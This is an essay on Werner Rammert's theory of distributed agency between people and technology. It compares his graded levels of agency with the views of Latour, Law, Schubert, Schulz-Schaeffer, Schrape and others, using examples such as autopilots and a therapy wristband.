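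Fritz and colleagues' criticism of Johnson is the one that best fits Rammert. Johnson distinguishes the causal agency of things, the intentional agency of people, and a third kind that arises when users, designers and computer systems work together. Fritz and colleagues consider these distinctions almost right but find the shared word "agency" misleading. Rammert also uses one word for the effect of a rudder and the decision of a pilot, and a reader who forgets the levels he distinguishes could easily take them for the same thing.

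However, a stricter vocabulary is not enough to identify the responsible person. Removing the AI system from the list of eight leaves seven candidates, and Fritz and colleagues do not explain how to choose among them. They also say that moral evaluation requires a precise description of the causal connections. Rammert's procedure is one way to produce such a description, so the two approaches are less opposed than their vocabularies suggest.

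In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026), the sociologist Kropp and the child psychiatrist Renner accept that agency is distributed and conclude that responsibility is too. They cite a 2016 German book by Rammert for the idea that agency in a network depends on configuration and coordination, and his 2002 text with Schulz-Schaeffer on technologies that go beyond passive tools. Their case combines observations from two research projects into the story of a boy called Noah, whose careful handwashing during the pandemic has become a compulsion. A wristband measures his heart rate variability and skin conductance, and alerts him when his stress rises. His therapists depend on sensor data whose processing they only partly understand and can hardly control. Kropp and Renner argue that responsibility becomes more fragmented the less such a network is coordinated, because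 the participants know too little about one another.

Kropp and Renner see a danger in their own position, because therapists, technicians and families may each assume that somebody else is taking care of the problem. They respond with seven guidelines. For example, designers should keep the system open to revision, and developers should keep checking its data and models. Therapists should remain able to judge a patient's progress without the sensor data, just as pilots use simulators to practise landing without the autopilot. They say that this is not a definitive answer.

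The guidelines are sensible as duties before anything has gone wrong, but they help less when a family wants to know who must answer for a badly calibrated wristband. Kropp and Renner hold that responsibility cannot be attributed to discrete actors, but they also insist that certain actors authorise the use of AI and that the AI is never one of them. Whoever approved the wristband is a discrete actor, so the family could reasonably start with them.

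Taking part in an event is different from being answerable for it, so Rammert's analysis does not by itself remove responsibility. But the analysis has no step for assigning responsibility, and in 2002 Rammert expressly left ethics and responsibility for another occasion. A researcher could add that step by recording who authorised each device, who could have foreseen its failure and who was able to stop it. On the flight to Tenerife, these may not all be the same person. People hold the pilot responsible because the pilot has command and control, but an automatic landing system can take away some of that control when it matters most.

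## The chapter beside others in the book, and its later readers

Rammert's method starts with a list of people, machines and programs, so a researcher has to tell the contributors apart before studying what they do together. In the abstract of the 2012 volume, Passoth and colleagues reverse this order by treating networks as forms of agency that produce "discrete and identifiable entities" such as humans, animals and technical artifacts. Taken strictly, this makes the pilot and the autopilot results of the network, so a study would list them at the end. Cornelius Schubert, Bruno Latour and John Law, who also wrote chapters for the volume, differ in how much of Rammert's starting point they could accept.

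### Breakdowns in the operating theatre

Schubert is the closest to Rammert, and later edited the collection *Berlin Keys to the Sociology of Technology* (2023) with Rammert's co-author Schulz-Schaeffer. Schubert's chapter, "Distributed Sleeping and Breathing", is about the agency of means in medical work. Its title suggests a question much like the one about the flight to Tenerife, namely who or what is breathing when a patient is under general anaesthesia. Drugs keep the patient asleep and a ventilator often moves air in and out of the lungs, while an anaesthetist adjusts both and watches the monitors.

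Schubert studied operating theatres as an ethnographer, and in his account of medical work, staff and machines act together as an ensemble. This is close to Rammert's constellation, but Schubert's term "means" puts more emphasis on use. A breathing tube is a means only while somebody uses it for an end, so on a pragmatist reading its agency depends on the work in progress as well as on its design.

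Such work often goes wrong. Schubert (2019), in *Repair as inquiry and improvisation*, describes how nurses and doctors routinely deal with breakdowns by looking for the causes on the spot and improvising remedies. Technical and organisational problems are often connected, and a technical fix may solve an organisational problem or the reverse. If two teams keep competing for one monitor, for example, buying a second ends their quarrel about scheduling.

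Schubert emphasizes how people handle uncertainty, whereas Rammert wants to rank what each contributor can do. The two interests complement each other, because breakdowns reveal Rammert's middle level, the ability to act differently, and his levels would help Schubert compare devices. For example, they would distinguish a ventilator that pumps at a fixed rate from one that adjusts to the patient's own attempts to breathe, though both serve the same purpose.

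### Latour's scripts

Latour's chapter, *What's the story?* (Latour, 2008), began as a lecture in Montreal, where the university was giving him an honorary doctorate. In the version for the volume, Latour speaks as the dean of a school whose board has to choose his successor. The candidates are an administrator, an academic and a mixture of the two. One director appeals to the founder's "blueprint" and the school's "DNA", and everyone turns to look at the founder's bronze bust. Latour points out that the board could have claimed the founder's approval for any of the three. The board works out what the school's essence was while deciding, so that essence does not determine the decision.

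Latour's main concept is the script, an instruction that people write at one time and follow at another. He and the chairman agree beforehand that his lecture will last fifty minutes, though they could have chosen sixty. At that point they are "above" the script. Once the lecture starts they are "under" it, and Latour has to stop at the agreed time. People move between these two positions all day, usually with several scripts that contradict one another. An organisation ceases to exist when its members stop writing and following scripts.

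In this account, people and scripts therefore act by turns, and the unit of study is the path a script takes among them. Latour refuses to treat the organisation as a larger being that contains its members. Following the sociologist Gabriel Tarde, he argues that the whole is always smaller than its parts, because the structure consists only of what various authors have written into the scripts. This conflicts with Rammert's acceptance of companies as collective actors, but not with his weaker claim that many activities together bring about a flight.

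Latour divides agency into kinds but doesn't grade it. Organising, politics, law, religion and science each have their own way of acting, which he calls a mode of existence, and each looks defective when judged by the standards of another. When Latour calls organisations flat, he means that nothing stands above the people and their tools. He doesn't mean that all agency is on a single level, which is the view Rammert objects to.

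A car's navigation system shows the difference. For Latour, its spoken directions are a script, like the lecture timetable. The driver follows them but stays watchful, and may switch the device off and ask a passer-by if it leads to the wrong part of town. Rammert would add that the device can calculate a new route after a missed turning, while a timetable can't correct itself. Latour has no term for this ability, but his vocabulary does cover how people move between giving instructions and carrying them out, which Rammert's levels leave out. For example, an air traffic controller may help to set a landing sequence and then have to work within it.

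Latour doesn't mention Rammert in the text, and his examples of scripts include no software agents that cooperate with one another. Latour and Rammert don't debate each other in their chapters, so readers have to work out the disagreement for themselves.

### One salmon or several?

John Law, who wrote the chapter "Reality Failures", is further from Rammert in his general position than Latour is. Law's essay on actor-network theory, translated into German as *Akteur-Netzwerk-Theorie und materiale Semiotik*, describes the theory as a loose collection of tools for studying how webs of relations continually generate everything in the social and natural worlds. According to the essay, nothing has reality or form outside the enactment of these relations. To enact something here means to bring it about by doing it.

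Law and Lien (2013), in *Slippery*, apply the idea to Atlantic salmon. They describe several practices in science and fish farming and argue that each enacts a different salmon because the practices differ. On this view, practices also enact agency, so the unit of study is the practice, and it makes no sense to ask how much agency a salmon has in general. The title "Reality Failures" suits this view, since people can fail to produce a reality that they have to keep producing.

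Rammert agrees with part of this. He too grades a thing's activity on a particular occasion and denies that it has agency regardless of its surroundings. But to compare occasions, he needs the thing to stay the same across them. If the pilots, the maintenance crew and the accident investigators each enact a different autopilot, a researcher who compares the autopilot's agency in a routine landing and in an accident report is comparing two objects. His claim that technology has become more active over the decades would be even harder to test.

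Law's position makes it hard to explain how a fish farmer and a biologist can disagree about whether salmon feel pain, since they disagree only if they are talking about the same fish. A researcher can accept that people handle and describe an autopilot differently in different settings and still hold that one program ran on board. This keeps the useful part of Law's argument, the warning to check whose description of the machine the researcher is grading.

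### Which of Rammert's texts did later writers use?

Soon after publication, the book by Passoth and colleagues was read outside the sociology of technology: Felix Girke reviewed it in 2012 in *Sociologus*, a journal of social anthropology. But a five-page review of a whole volume is weak evidence for the influence of one chapter, and citations are a better guide.

Two works in the record are in German, and the others are in English. Jungmann's *Die Praxis kollektiven Handelns* (2019) develops a theory of collective action, and Hoppe and Lipp's *Editorial* (2017) introduces an issue of the journal *Behemoth*.

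| Later work | Texts it draws on |
|---|---|
| *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) | The 2002 model, papers of 2007 and 2008, and a 2011 working paper with the chapter's title |
| Hoppe and Lipp | A text by Rammert from 2004 |
| Jungmann | The 2002 model, and the 2012 volume as a whole |
| Schrape | The 2002 model, its 2023 revision and the 2008 paper |
| Kropp and Renner (2026) | The 2002 model and a German book of 2016 |

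The 2002 model appears most often. Schrape, who relies heavily on Rammert, doesn't cite the 2012 chapter. Five works are too few to estimate how often the chapter has been cited, but they suggest that its argument spread mainly through other texts. One likely reason is that Rammert had already published most of it. The three levels are in the 2002 paper, and the flight to Tenerife is in the 2008 paper, which is free to read.

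The 2015 entry is the most informative because it quotes the working-paper version of the chapter. That version kept the three levels and used an intelligent air traffic system as an example of mixed constellations. According to these quotations, Rammert held that agency arises in interaction and that observers can see it only where the parties depend on one another. He described the relationship between people and technical objects as moving from fixed and instrumental towards a flexible partnership.

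He also called the agency of technical objects "a practical fiction that has real consequences". This fits awkwardly with the abstract of Rammert (2008), where he insisted that advanced technologies take part in action with real effects and not only metaphorically. The two claims can be reconciled, because the fiction guides what engineers build, and the real effects come from what they have built. Engineers who think of programs as negotiating partners, for example, build them to make and reject offers, and the programs then do exchange offers. Still, "fiction" is a risky word for someone who wants to observe agency as well as explain why people ascribe it.

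### Four dimensions instead of one ladder

The 2015 framework is a reply to this idea of a fiction. It concerns social computing systems, in which many programs, sometimes together with people, simulate or coordinate social processes, such as the work of emergency services after a disaster. The framework includes a modified form of Rammert's activity steps, but only as one of four separate dimensions. The others are adaptivity, interaction, and the "personification of others", which means treating another party as having dispositions or goals of its own.

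Each kind of agent has four values, written as (activity, adaptivity, interaction, personification), which describe the most that kind of agent can do. A second set, with a time attached, describes what a particular agent is doing at that moment. Activity and adaptivity define what an agent can do alone, and interaction and personification apply when agents act jointly. An agent counts as acting, instead of merely behaving, only if it can learn and adapt.

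Scoring agents on four separate dimensions distinguishes qualities that Rammert's five steps combine, but it no longer puts all agents in one order. One agent clearly ranks above another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. But a robot that learns its way around a room alone and a swarm of simple programs that constantly exchange signals each score higher on a different dimension. Ranking them by agency requires deciding how much each dimension counts, which the four scores alone don't determine.

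The author mainly criticizes Rammert for looking only at snapshots of action and leaving out how abilities develop, including simple learning by trial and error. This is partly unfair, because Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer had placed learning software high on the level of contingency. But Rammert lacks a way to record the learning itself from one occasion to the next, which the values with a time attached provide.

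A further change is to distinguish what a system could do from what it does. The same emergency program can run in a test with simulated fire engines or direct real ones. The author therefore recommends studying the designers' model of the system as well as its behaviour, since the model shows options that nobody has yet seen the system use. Rammert's researcher would then not have to wait for a breakdown. This approach works best for programs whose rules engineers have written down. Schrape points out that artificial neural networks run on millions of opaque internal parameters, and that people find their outputs hard to reconstruct or explain. Researchers studying such systems have to go back to testing behaviour, and the designers' model helps them less.

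### Positions and the things that fill them

Schulz-Schaeffer, Rammert's co-author on the 2002 model, later took a different approach to mixed constellations. *The position fields of technology* (Schulz-Schaeffer, 2016) starts from a puzzle about innovation. The parts of a successful innovation have to adapt to one another, which suggests that they are alike, yet they include both people and objects and differ in almost every other way too.

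Actor-network theorists had dealt with this by giving everything a role. In his study of the French electricity company EDF's attempt to launch an electric car in the early 1970s, Michel Callon described roles for fuel cells and electrons as well as for consumers and ministries. Schulz-Schaeffer finds the language useful but objects to the claim that such roles determine the identity of whoever takes them on. In another of Callon's cases, scientists persuaded fishermen to help cultivate scallops, and Schulz-Schaeffer doubts that this changed a fisherman's identity very much. The same holds for objects. Households in eighteenth-century England used a "dumb waiter", a stand that held food and drink so that people could dine without a servant in the room to overhear them, and it was still a piece of furniture even though it had taken over a waiter's role.

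His solution comes from sociological role theory, which distinguishes a person from the position they hold and the role attached to it. In an innovation, the set of positions adapts, and the people or objects in them change only as far as their positions require. A position exists only in relation to others, as a teacher's does to a student's, and one person or object can hold several. He argues that every successful innovation has at least two fields of positions, one for producing the technical effect and one for using it.

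In the flight example, this separates two positions that Rammert's levels do not distinguish. A pilot holds a functional position, steering the aircraft, and a social one, commanding it. The autopilot can hold the functional position for hours without ever holding the social one. Unlike a grade for each contributor's flexibility, this distinction explains why people still treat the pilot as the one in charge after a program has taken over most of the steering.

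Schulz-Schaeffer also wants to use positions to determine where a network ends. Latour's door-closer works only if visitors arrive, and they arrive only if there are maps and roads. Madeleine Akrich, another actor-network theorist, admitted that the analyst has no reason to stop except weariness. If a position is defined by its relations to other positions, those relations should form a limited set. This helps with the door-closer, because roads are not part of its definition. But a teacher's position also depends on a head teacher, an examination board and a ministry, so the chain can still grow long. Positions also do not replace levels, which describe a different aspect of the same constellation, because a fixed-rate pump and a learning program may occupy the same position in turn.

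### More levels for artificial intelligence

Schrape applies the model to generative AI. He splits Rammert's middle level in two, separating the choice among given options from the creation of new ones. Above intention he adds a fifth level, "cognitive transfer", the ability to carry knowledge from one area of experience to another. For example, John Boyd Dunlop developed the air-filled bicycle tyre after working with rubber as a veterinarian, and Bette Nesmith Graham, a secretary who painted in her free time, invented correction fluid for typing errors.

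Schrape adds this level in response to the 2023 revision of the model, where Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer argue that people's intentions are much less individual than people like to think, because they mostly follow shared scripts for familiar situations. They add that if such scripts can exist in a culture, they can also exist in technical form, and people and machines might then replace one another even on the level of intention. Schrape accepts much of this but replies that scripts don't explain actions that break with expectations and succeed, which the fifth level is meant to cover.

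The split in the middle level is harder to apply than it looks. Schrape counts navigation systems among the devices that create new courses of action. Their routes may be new to the driver, but the road map and the search rules already contained all of them. Whether the device chooses between options or creates new ones depends on whether the observer counts the possible routes as given in advance.

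Comparing famous inventors with ordinary software on the fifth level is unfair, because Dunlop and Graham were exceptional and most people go through a working day without inventing anything. Grading activity on particular occasions, as Rammert does, would help. It is also unclear what counts as evidence. A machine can qualify by its results if a useful transfer between fields is enough, but not if it also needs the experiences and social ties that people gather over a lifetime, which Schrape stresses. He writes that technology could in principle reach every level, which favours the first reading. His judgement that publicly known AI systems were weak on the top two levels dates from March 2025 and does not describe the systems of late 2026.

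### The "post-ANT" programme

Hoppe and Lipp note that German-speaking sociologists now discuss the agency of non-humans and have developed their own concepts from the idea, and they cite Rammert as an example. They criticise these discussions for treating materiality mostly as something that stabilises action and order.

This applies to only half of Rammert's work. Software agents interest him because they can surprise people and change how work proceeds, rather than stabilise it. He thinks the vocabulary of mechanics is enough for simple objects such as hammers and rudders, which in his account mostly do what they always do. But metal cracks, and a rudder that has been passive for twenty years can suddenly upset an entire constellation without having any options to choose from. Rammert can register this as a causal effect, but his interest in flexible programs gives him little reason to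 look for it. Schubert's attention to breakdowns helps correct this.

Rammert's own answer to actor-network theory is now available in English as a book, *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology* (2025). The publisher says Rammert introduces a "post-ANT sociological research program". The label fits because he builds on Latour and adds levels of agency. It may also mislead, because STS scholars often use "post-ANT" for an approach that Law helped to develop, in which practices enact several realities, and Rammert does not follow that approach. The publisher also promises an account of "how autonomy and control are distributed and attributed across diverse agencies". A researcher can find out how control is distributed by watching what a system and its users do, but has to ask people, or study how they talk, to learn whom they attribute it to.
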